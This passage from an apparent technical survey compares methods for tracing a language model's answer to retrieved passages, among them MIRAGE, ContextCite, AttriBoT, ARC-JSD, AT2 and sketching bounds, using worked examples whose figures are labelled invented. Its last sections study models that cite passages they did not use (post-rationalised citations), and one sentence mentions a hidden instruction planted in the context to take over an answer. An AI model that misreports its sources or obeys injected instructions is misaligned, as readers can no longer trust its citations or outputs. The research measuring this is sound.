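Qi and colleagues set the step 2 threshold in two ways. The calibrated version uses the value that gives the best agreement with human labels on a small sample. The uncalibrated version, which PECoRe also used, needs no labels and sets the threshold to the mean of the divergence scores plus one standard deviation.

Suppose five tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 3.3. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so the threshold is 2.05 and the rule selects only the last token. But if the scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, the threshold is 0.022 and the rule still selects the last token, even though almost nothing in the text depends on the passages. Conversely, if the scores are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, the threshold is 3.6 and the rule selects nothing, even though almost all of the text depends on the passages.

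The paper is inconsistent about which tokens go into the mean. Its method section defines the scores for one sentence of the answer, while its discussion of long answers refers to the scores of the whole answer. A modified copy of the MIRAGE code hosted by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute computes one threshold for the whole answer and applies it to each sentence. The original code probably did the same, since a separate threshold for each sentence would leave few sentences without a citation, and Qi and colleagues report many uncited sentences.

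The difference matters for the answer about the tower. Suppose its 18 words have an average divergence of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.77, which gives a threshold of 1.12 for the whole answer. The word scores below are invented.

| Sentence | Highest scores | Selected with its own threshold | Selected with one threshold for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | "opened" 0.08 | "opened" | None |
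| Its lifts closed on 3 May. | "3" 3.32, "closed" 1.20 | "3" | "3", "closed" |
| The repairs cost two million euros. | "repairs" 0.50 | "repairs" | None |

With separate thresholds, the invented cost would probably get a citation to Passage 2, because that passage made the word "repairs" more likely. A single threshold avoids this, but it also leaves 1889 uncited. The model may not have used Passage 1 for the year, since it could predict it from memory. But a reader who takes a missing citation as a warning would distrust a claim that Passage 1 supports.

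"Top 5%" in step 5 is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the range of scores or to the number of tokens. The RPI copy uses the range, keeping passage tokens whose scores fall in the top 5% of the span between the lowest and highest score. If the scores run from 0 to 0.40, it keeps tokens that score at least 0.38, and there may be only one. Keeping 5% of the tokens would mean keeping 50 from a 1,000-token context, probably spread over several passages. The RPI copy also allows at most three citations per sentence. According to the documentation for the original code of *Toward faithful answer attribution with model internals* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), the defaults are one standard deviation and 5%, and the program can also process answers written earlier.

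### Agreement with human judgments

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short answers to factual questions in five languages. Annotators had labeled whether each retrieved document supported the answer. The dataset doesn't preserve the order in which the generator saw the documents, so they shuffled the documents up to 200 times, stopping if the same model reproduced the recorded answer. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test items. They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an entailment checker with 11 billion parameters. The MIRAGE figures below use the top 5% setting.

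| Method | Average agreement | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0% | Bengali, 33.8% | Japanese, 86.5% |
| TRUE, after translation into English | 84.2% | Russian, 81.7% | Japanese, 90.5% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated | 86.7% | Finnish, 83.0% | Japanese, 91.4% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 83.4% | Finnish, 80.1% | Japanese, 89.2% |

MIRAGE's main advantage here is that it needs neither a second model nor a translation system. The calibrated version used 142 labelled examples and beat TRUE with translation by fewer than 30 items. Without calibration, MIRAGE did slightly worse than TRUE with translation.

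Qi and colleagues also ran a simpler test on all 4,720 items. They forced the model to reproduce each recorded answer with one document at a time and used only the divergence to decide whether the answer depended on that document. The calibrated version agreed with the human labels 86.9% of the time. Specialised checkers did better, with 92.2% for an entailment model fine-tuned on a million examples and 94.1% for Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on 250. The divergence alone did about as well here as the complete method did on the smaller set, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell how much the gradient contributes.

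The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so these figures are limited evidence of whether the model used that document. If the model answered from memory and a document happened to agree, a method that measured use perfectly would disagree with the human label.

### Citations in longer answers

The second test used ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with five retrieved documents per question. Two 7-billion-parameter models wrote answers with their own citations. Qi and colleagues then removed those citations and used MIRAGE to attribute the same text without calibration.

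These answers had no human labels, so the evaluation used TRUE to judge the citations. Recall measures how often a sentence's cited documents together imply it, and precision falls when one of those citations isn't needed to imply the sentence. A sentence without a citation scores zero on both.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
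| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE, top 3 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE, top 3 | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly improved Zephyr's citations. For Llama 2, F1 was only 1.6 points higher, and precision was more than 11 points lower.

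Much of the gain comes from citing more sentences. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a valid citation, so its recall couldn't exceed 45.5%. Its actual recall was 24.3%, which means the cited documents implied about 53% of the sentences it did cite. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives about 53%. These models may have cited only the easiest sentences, so the figure would probably be lower if they had cited them all. Still, a newer model that follows citation instructions reliably would leave MIRAGE less room to improve on its citations.

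MIRAGE also did worse when the prompt didn't ask for citations. Its best F1 fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models followed the documents less closely without that instruction. The answers were correct slightly more often, so asking for citations may make answers easier to attribute but slightly less accurate.

### When the judge and MIRAGE disagree

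TRUE is an odd choice for evaluating MIRAGE, because it checks whether a document supports a claim, while MIRAGE measures whether the document influenced the answer. In one answer about why airlines overbook flights, Zephyr attributed a claim to "Science ABC", a website named in the titles of two retrieved documents. MIRAGE cited both because both made the name more likely, but TRUE classified only the one that explained the practice as support. MIRAGE may have been right about which documents influenced the name, but a reader who followed the citation to the other document would find no evidence for the claim. In another answer, MIRAGE cited a document only because its heading contained the word "Document", which the model had repeated.

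In one example, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a security alarm's keypad can prevent false alarms. Self-citation and TRUE both linked this sentence to a retrieved document, which explained that entering a code stops the siren after someone sets it off by accident. MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, because stopping an alarm isn't the same as preventing one. When Zephyr wrote in another sample that a person could cancel the alarm with a password, MIRAGE did cite the document.

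They are right that TRUE missed the difference, but this only shows that the document doesn't support the sentence. The code and the keypad may well have come from the document, which the model then misread. In that case, MIRAGE missed the kind of influence it should detect. The sentence's scores may also have been low only relative to the rest of the answer. Deleting the document and recomputing the sentence's probability would give better evidence of influence than either method's result.

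### The cost of the gradients

If $F$ is the cost of a forward pass, $B$ the cost of a backward pass and $n$ the number of selected tokens, MIRAGE costs

$$2F + nB$$

A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. With two selected words, as in the answer about the tower, the total equals about six forward passes. The mean-plus-one-standard-deviation rule never selects more than half the tokens, but a long answer can still require dozens of backward passes. Each backward pass also uses a lot of memory because it needs the stored intermediate results for the whole prompt.

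Qi and colleagues say that MIRAGE can use about as much compute as TRUE, or less, for generators with fewer than 10 billion parameters, since TRUE needs several passes through an 11-billion-parameter model. They expect MIRAGE to need significantly more compute with larger models and longer contexts. They suggest using a smaller observer model to reduce this, but haven't tested whether the attributions would still be accurate.

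In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that MIRAGE takes slightly more than four times as much computation as their own method, ARC-JSD, which removes one context sentence at a time and measures the change in the model's predictions. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, however, their formula requires about two selected answer tokens for every sentence in the context. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the context averages 94 sentences, which implies 187 selected tokens. For a one-sentence answer, five would be more realistic. MIRAGE would then take as much computation as 12 forward passes, compared with 94 for ARC-JSD.

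Accuracy is a separate reason to consider removal. In Li and colleagues' tests on MuSiQue, ARC-JSD identified the evidence sentence marked in the dataset more accurately than MIRAGE and the other baselines, by an average of about 10.7%. Li and colleagues included MIRAGE by adding up its token scores for each context sentence, so the comparison with it depends partly on that conversion.

### Attention as a cheaper signal

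A model computes its attention weights anyway, so using them for attribution takes little extra computation. But averaging the weights over all heads gives unreliable results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates why with a question about the shortest field goal by an American football player. When the model Phi-3.5-mini answered, a head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words.

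Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a passage or sentence $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to $s$, averaged over the answer tokens, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the learned coefficient. To fit the coefficients, they remove random parts of the context in training examples and measure how the probability of the answer changes. A new answer then needs no removals, whereas ContextCite has to repeat them each time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that make many removals for every answer, at several times less cost. They also used it to delete unimportant parts of the context, which improved answers on HotpotQA.

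*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images while the model is still writing. It uses attention weights to predict how the text would change if the model couldn't attend to a region of the image. The method could also cite passages during generation, but someone would first have to fit and test the coefficients for text.

AttnAttrib, from *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025), uses a single attention head. To find it, Basu and colleagues wrote short contexts that contradicted well-known facts, such as one that placed Seattle's Space Needle in New York. They then replaced the outputs of individual model components with outputs from a run on unrelated text and measured how much the answer's probability fell. About ten heads accounted for most of the effect when a model answered from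 the context. One of these heads concentrated its attention on the words containing the answer, so its attention weights could identify the source of the answer without another pass through the model.

However, Basu and colleagues found that these heads still attended strongly to the answer in the context when the model answered from memory. In the answer about the tower, such a head could attend strongly to "1889" in Passage 1 even if the year came from the model's parametric knowledge. AttnAttrib can therefore help a reader find supporting text, but its attention weights don't show that the model used that text.

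### Alternatives to the gradient

MIRAGE can use other attribution methods in step 4. Qi and colleagues name three that require only forward passes, but didn't test them. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together to follow information that reaches the answer through intermediate positions. It leaves out the feed-forward layers and the content that each head transfers. Value zeroing removes one token's contribution to the attention heads and measures how much the hidden states at other positions change. This intervenes on the model's computation, but a hidden state can change without changing the next word. ALTI-Logit, which Li and colleagues used as a baseline, adds up each context token's contributions to the generated token's score, layer by layer. The online demonstration, Hugging Face's *MIRAGE*, uses AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation.

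Another approach compares the hidden states of answer tokens with those of passage tokens and cites the most similar text. Qi and colleagues object that similarity doesn't show whether the passage influenced the answer. The mentions of "1889" in the passage and the answer would probably have similar hidden states whether the model copied the year or remembered it.

### Feature graphs by paragraph

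A gradient score identifies words in a passage, but it doesn't show how the model used them. Attribution graphs are meant to show this by connecting the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. A graph with separate features for every token quickly becomes too large to read. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, June 2026) makes the graph more compact by averaging the hidden states over a whole paragraph or conversation turn, then extracting one set of features from the average. The method uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects the output and features in later layers.

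They tested the graphs on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. Each of eight queries targeted one paragraph. For example, a multiplication problem targeted the instruction to show calculations step by step. The target paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than with a neutral query, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. In four of the eight cases it was still below 8.3%, the share each paragraph would get from an equal split. The wrong paragraph therefore often had the largest share, and only the comparison with the neutral query pointed to the target.

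Graphs that summed token-level features gave almost the same increases, so averaging made the graphs smaller but not more accurate. The paragraphs were also instructions rather than retrieved passages, and each was about a different subject, which made them easier to tell apart than several passages about the same tower would be.

Der and colleagues checked their estimates by changing individual features in 300 conversations and measuring the effect on later features. The direction of the effect matched the estimate nearly every time, but the estimated sizes became less accurate as the conversations grew longer.

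### Why internal access doesn't establish use

MIRAGE first removes all the passages and measures how the predictions change, which gives causal evidence that a token depends on the passages as a group. It then uses gradients to single out particular passages without removing any. The gradients estimate the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, and deleting a word or a whole passage is a much larger change.

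A gradient can be small because a passage has made the model certain. In a choice between two tokens, the gradient includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the written token. This factor is 0.24 when $p$ is 0.60 but 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. It scales the scores of all passage words equally, so their ranking for one answer token doesn't change. But adding scores across answer tokens gives the least weight to the tokens the model is most certain about. Using log-probabilities removes this factor, and the RPI copy sets that option.

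The length of a gradient also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely. If a third passage said that the lifts closed on 5 May, its "5" would make "3" less likely but could still get a high score. MIRAGE might then cite a passage that contradicts the answer. Running an entailment checker on the cited passages would catch the contradiction.

Researchers can get causal evidence by changing a model's internals. Van Dort and Heuss ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document and copied activations from one run into the other. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to add a citation, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The hidden state at the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether the model added a citation. These results show which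 components produce citations in general, but not whether a particular citation identifies the passage the model used.

Passage-level attribution has also done poorly at separating passages the model used from those it only cited. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), such methods had a mean AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the context contrast at the disputed token. Qi and colleagues write that the most faithful method would remove every possible combination of context elements, but they consider this impractical for long answers and contexts.

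## Tracing an answer to passages by removing them

A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change to a passage, while removing the passage measures its full effect. The system keeps the finished answer fixed, deletes one source from the prompt and recomputes the answer's probability. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of source $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log P(y \mid q, C) - \log P(y \mid q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

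Here $C$ is the full set of sources, which can be passages, paragraphs or single sentences. A score of zero means the answer is just as likely without the source, and a negative score means the source made the answer less likely.

### Two copies of the same notice

Suppose the retriever returns the operator's notice about the lifts (Passage 2) and a news item that repeats it (Passage 3). The model writes "Its lifts closed on 3 May", with these invented values:

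| Copies in the prompt | Log-probability of the sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Neither | −4.00 | 0.02 |

Removing one copy lowers the log-probability by only 0.05, which is each passage's leave-one-out score. Removing both lowers it by 3.90, but a system that cites only high-scoring passages would cite nothing.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives a different result. It adds the passages to the prompt in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If Passage 2 comes first, it raises the log-probability from −4.00 to −0.15, a gain of 3.85. If it comes second, it adds 0.05. The average is 1.95, and by symmetry Passage 3 also gets 1.95. For $n$ sources, with $v(S)$ as the log-probability given only the sources in $S$, the value is

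$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{s_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{s_i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The leave-one-out score shows what would have happened if the retriever had missed one passage. Here almost nothing would have changed, because the other copy was enough. The Shapley value divides the total effect of 3.90 among the passages. It doesn't show that the two copies are interchangeable, since a passage with no duplicate whose removal always had an effect of 1.95 would get the same value. Neither number identifies which copy the model took the date from.

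Computing an exact Shapley value requires the answer's probability under all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ passages. A system can easily test the 32 subsets of five passages, but twenty passages have more than a million.

### ContextCite: random removals and a linear model

For longer contexts, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a simple model to a small sample of the subsets:

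1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. Compute the probability $p$ of the original answer with each subset.
4. Fit a linear model to the results and use its weights as the attribution scores.

With $v_i$ equal to 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

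The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sources matter, the number of removals needed grows roughly with $k \log d$, so doubling the context requires few extra removals. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, and the same runs can score every statement in the answer.

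The main experiment used Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from two question-answering sets and a set of news summaries. It measured how far the answer's log-probability fell without the highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores ranked new random removals by their effect on that probability. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and similarity in meaning. Both measures remove text, which favours methods that do the same. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) adds that such measures can't detect misleading scores that arise when the model has already learned a fact in training.

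Llama 3 8B was also better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only ContextCite's top-scoring sources instead of the whole context. In another test, where the context contained a hidden instruction meant to take over the answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when several sources contain the same information. Fitting it to all four cases in the table above, without the LASSO penalty, gives each copy of the notice a weight of 3.1. This divides the credit equally, as the Shapley value does. But the model predicts that removing one copy will lower the sentence's probability to 0.62, when the actual figure is 0.86. More copies also make the sampling harder. With five copies, a random subset leaves out all of them once in 32 draws on average, and there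 is a 36% chance that none of 32 draws will leave out all five. The sample would then contain no sign that the answer depends on the notice.

Removal can also fail when one sentence depends on another. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place while source passages are removed. The source of the birth year may therefore get no credit for the age. Deleting a source sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for instance by making "he" refer to a different person.

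### AttriBoT: making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out needs one run with the full context and one more for each source. Liu and colleagues reduce this cost in three ways.

The first is caching. A transformer reads from left to right, so deleting the tenth sentence doesn't affect the model's calculations for the first nine. AttriBoT stores and reuses these calculations. This should theoretically halve the work, and it made the process about 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost no change in the scores.

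The second is to work down a hierarchy. AttriBoT first removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the paragraphs with the highest scores, and then removes each sentence in turn from this shortened context. Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of five sentences each. Removing every sentence in turn means processing 50 prompts of 49 sentences, or 2,450 sentences. If AttriBoT keeps two paragraphs, it processes ten prompts of 45 sentences and then ten of nine, or 540 sentences.

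The third is to compute the scores for the large model's answer with a smaller proxy model from the same family. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and scores from a 1B model correlated at 0.88. Alternatively, the proxy can select candidate sentences for the large model to rescore. The 8B model's top ten sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores in the 70B model.

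Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. The tests covered three question-answering datasets, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as the large models. AttriBoT recovered the highest-scoring sources better than ContextCite with the same amount of compute. However, the comparison was based on the large model's leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce.

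Duplicates also undermine the hierarchy, which relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, but HotpotQA's paragraphs come from different Wikipedia pages, so repeated facts are probably less common there than in search results about one event. If the two copies of the notice are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores 0.05 and AttriBoT may discard both in the first round. If they are in the same paragraph, that paragraph scores 3.90 and stays, but each copy then scores 0.05 in the second round.

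### ARC-JSD: comparing whole distributions

Li and colleagues also remove one sentence at a time, but they measure the change in the full next-token distribution at each answer token:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_j \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid q, C, y_{<j}),\; P(\cdot \mid q, C \setminus \{c_i\}, y_{<j})\big)$$

The method attributes the answer to the sentence with the highest total. The divergence, like the length of a gradient, has no sign, so that sentence may contradict the answer.

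One of the paper's examples contains natural redundancy. The question asks for the birth date of the person who was part of Ratata, a Swedish pop group, and Qwen2 7B answers with the birth date of the singer Mauro Scocco. The sentence with that date scores 18.64, while the sentence that says Scocco fronted Ratata scores only 0.11. The answer depends on Scocco's connection to Ratata, but the model can also get that connection from another sentence in the context, which mentions his career "after Ratata".

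The main experiment measured how often the top-ranked sentence matched the one the dataset marks as evidence. This tests whether the sentence supports the answer more than whether the model used it. The experiment covered four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. ARC-JSD's advantage over the other methods also held for Llama 3.1 8B and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD is up to three times faster than the other methods. However, their formula for ContextCite's computation squares the number of removals and ignores the length of the context. By this formula, ContextCite with 256 removals needs 7.5 times as much computation as ARC-JSD on MuSiQue, where contexts average 94 sentences. If we count the text read in each run, the ratio is about 1.4. By the same count, ContextCite with 32 removals needs about a sixth of ARC-JSD's computation.

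They also suggest marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. This would be a useful warning, but duplicates can trigger it by mistake. If only the prediction at the "3" changes in the notice example, and all other tokens are grouped together, removing one copy gives a divergence of about 0.003 bits. The system would report that the model used no passage, although removing both copies cuts the sentence's probability from 0.90 to 0.02. The scale of the published scores is also unclear. Each token can add at most one bit, yet a source for the short answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" scores 41.86.

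### AT2: learning to predict removals

AT2, described in the previous section, makes its removals in advance to learn how much to rely on each attention head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite would use the same number of passes to attribute 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only if a system attributes more than 2,000 answers with one model.

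AT2 removes text by blocking the model's attention to it, so the other words keep their positions. It clearly outperformed gradients and average attention in the main experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Training AT2 on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. AT2 also traced a DeepSeek-R1 model's final answers to its written reasoning, which helps when a model reasons about the passages before answering.

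With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, AT2 took less than half as long as a single forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. The published tests don't isolate redundant passages, so it is unknown how AT2 would divide credit between two copies of the notice.

### A guaranteed number of evaluations

None of the faster methods above has a proven limit on its error. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved such a limit for leave-one-out scores in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), under an assumption about how the model responds to partial removals.

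They give each of the $n$ context tokens a downweight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Every attention head multiplies its weight on the token by $1 - w_i$ and rescales the rest, so 0 keeps the token and 1 removes it. Let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the fixed answer. Near the full context, where all the downweights are 0, $\phi$ has a Taylor expansion. The first-order terms are the gradient, and the higher-order terms describe curvature and interactions between tokens. If $T^{(r)}$ contains all the coefficients of order $r$, the stability assumption is

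$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The proof needs $\alpha(4)$ to be finite, so each further order has a limit four times smaller than the one before.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the value and gradient at the full context, which gives the first two parts of the expansion exactly.
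2. Choose a random direction and compute how the gradient changes along it, up to a fixed order. One such calculation, called a sketch, provides information about every token at once.
3. Repeat this with other directions and average the estimates for each token, discarding the most extreme ones.
4. Remove the tokens with the most uncertain estimates one at a time to get their exact scores.

With a fixed chance of failure, all the estimates are within about $\varepsilon$ of the true values after a number of evaluations proportional to

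$$\min\Big\{n,\; \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\Big\}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the length of the context. An adaptation of an earlier sketching method would need a number that grows with $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Their proof uses functions of the form $w^\top A w$, for which the leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of the matrix $A$. Each evaluation gives only the product of $A$ with one or two chosen vectors, and estimating the whole diagonal from such products requires at least this order of evaluations. The bound applies to algorithms that use only the function's values and derivatives, so an algorithm that exploits the structure of the network could still do better.

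Their experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a prompt with 12 short texts. The seventh stated that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and the question asked for the colour. They removed the seventh text directly, because its gradient was the largest, and used eight sketches per trial to estimate the scores of the other 11. Over 128 trials, the estimates varied less than those from the earlier sketching method. The estimated size of the Taylor terms fell over the four orders tested, as stability requires. But they measured this with the seventh text always present, so the result doesn't show stability for the text that contained the answer. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing all 12 texts directly may be faster.

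The guarantee requires stability, which nobody has proved for language models and which may depend on how passages are downweighted. The error limit, $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$, also grows with $\alpha(4)$, and redundancy makes $\alpha(4)$ large. In the notice example, removing both copies has an effect 3.80 larger than the sum of the two leave-one-out scores. Only the interaction terms can account for that difference, and by the stability formula they require an $\alpha(4)$ of at least 25. With $\varepsilon = 1/16$, the estimates could then be wrong by about 1.6, compared with a true score of 0.05.

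With the constants in the proof, $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 1% chance of failure require about 19,500 evaluations, so the proven saving begins only when a context has more tokens than that. Each evaluation also takes more computation than a forward pass. The constants are probably far from the best possible, but larger experiments are needed to find how many sketches are enough in practice. Even perfect estimates would be leave-one-out scores, which miss duplicated passages and don't measure whether a passage supports the answer.

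### Training a model to cite what it used

Removal scores can also teach a model to write better citations. Li and colleagues describe SelfCite, a 2025 method from Chuang and colleagues, as fine-tuning with rewards based on a "probability drop" and a "probability hold". The drop tests necessity, or whether the answer becomes less likely without the cited text. The hold tests sufficiency, or whether the answer stays likely with only the cited text. For a set of cited sources $E$, these can be written as

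$$\text{drop} = \log P(y \mid q, C) - \log P(y \mid q, C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log P(y \mid q, E) - \log P(y \mid q, C)$$

The table applies them to the sentence about the lifts, assuming that the encyclopedia passage (Passage 1) has no effect on it.

| Cited passages | Drop | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0 | −3.90 |
| Passage 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Passages 2 and 3 | 3.90 | 0 |
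| All three | 3.90 | 0 |

The sufficiency reward alone is enough to reject Passage 1, but it is nearly the same whether the model cites one copy of the notice or both. The necessity reward is much higher when the model cites both. Neither reward penalises the unnecessary citation in the last row, so training also needs some limit on how much the model cites.

SelfCite uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely. It uses removal scores to choose the better citation in each pair, so nobody has to label the examples. After training, the model can cite quickly because it writes citations as ordinary text, without removing passages for each answer. However, a good average reward in training doesn't prove that any particular citation is faithful.

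### Choosing a method

The table assumes $K$ sources and a finished answer.

| Method | Cost per answer | Access needed | Two copies of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset | $2^K$ runs | Probability of a fixed answer | Shows single and joint effects |
| Leave-one-out | $K+1$ runs | Probability of a fixed answer | Both score near zero |
| ContextCite | 32 or more runs on about half the context | Probability of a fixed answer | Divides the credit if the sample omits both |
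| AttriBoT | Up to 300 times less than leave-one-out | A smaller open model of the same family | Both score near zero |
| ARC-JSD | $K+1$ runs | Full next-token distributions | Both score near zero |
| AT2 | Under half a run, after training | Attention weights | Untested |
| Sketching | Independent of $K$ for long contexts | Weights and derivatives | Both score near zero |

With up to five passages, testing every subset is best because it takes no more runs than ContextCite's smallest setting and gives both leave-one-out scores and exact Shapley values. With more passages, the system should first group those that repeat the same information and remove each group as a unit. For the two copies of the notice, this gives the correct joint effect of 3.90. Leave-one-out with caching is practical for a few dozen groups, and the system can then search the highest-scoring groups for the decisive sentence.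 ContextCite is better when the context has hundreds of sentences and the repetition is hard to find in advance, for example because the sources word the same fact differently.

If the generator is closed, an observer model can reread the answer, as in Bouke's detector, but AttriBoT's high correlations apply only to models from the same family. When citations must appear with each sentence, AT2 is the fastest option that doesn't retrain the generator. When they can appear later, the system can show the answer first and add citations once the removal runs finish.

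A few real removals can test any of the approximations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some of ContextCite's random removals out of the fit and checking whether the linear model predicts their effects. The same test works for AT2, and it should include removing several similar passages together.

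## Testing whether a cited passage was used

A model that cites Passage 1 for "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" may have taken the year from its training data and added the citation afterwards, which is called post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests for this. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its answer or draw on another source. If someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same. Failing either test is evidence against a citation, but passing both doesn't prove that the model used the passage.

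### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took a phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

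In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Their main version works as follows:

1. The model answers from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes the four consecutive words of a sentence that have the most characters and appends them to a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages.
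4. The program finds the new sentence closest in wording to the original and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

They also added a control that repeats the second run without the planted words. Subtracting the control rate from the planted rate gives the effect of the words. In the main version, the control rate has to be zero because the prompt without the four words is identical to the first one. The model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its first answer.

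In another version, the planted passage is one that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the model cites the planted passage in 79% to 90% of cases. The control rate is 100%, however, so the planted words made a citation less likely. With the stricter scoring of step 4, the effect is 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the same phrase, so counting citations elsewhere in the answer doesn't explain their 55%.

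The table shows the main version's results as percentages of claims. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
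| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The training didn't reduce the rate, which is what one would expect if the reward never depends on the citations. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when a citation anywhere in the answer counted. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it would probably have detected a halving of the rate on Natural Questions, but not a smaller improvement. The agents had learned to search over several turns, but in this study they had to answer in one turn from passages they hadn't chosen. Their citations might be better when they can search as they were trained to.

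### What a moved citation proves

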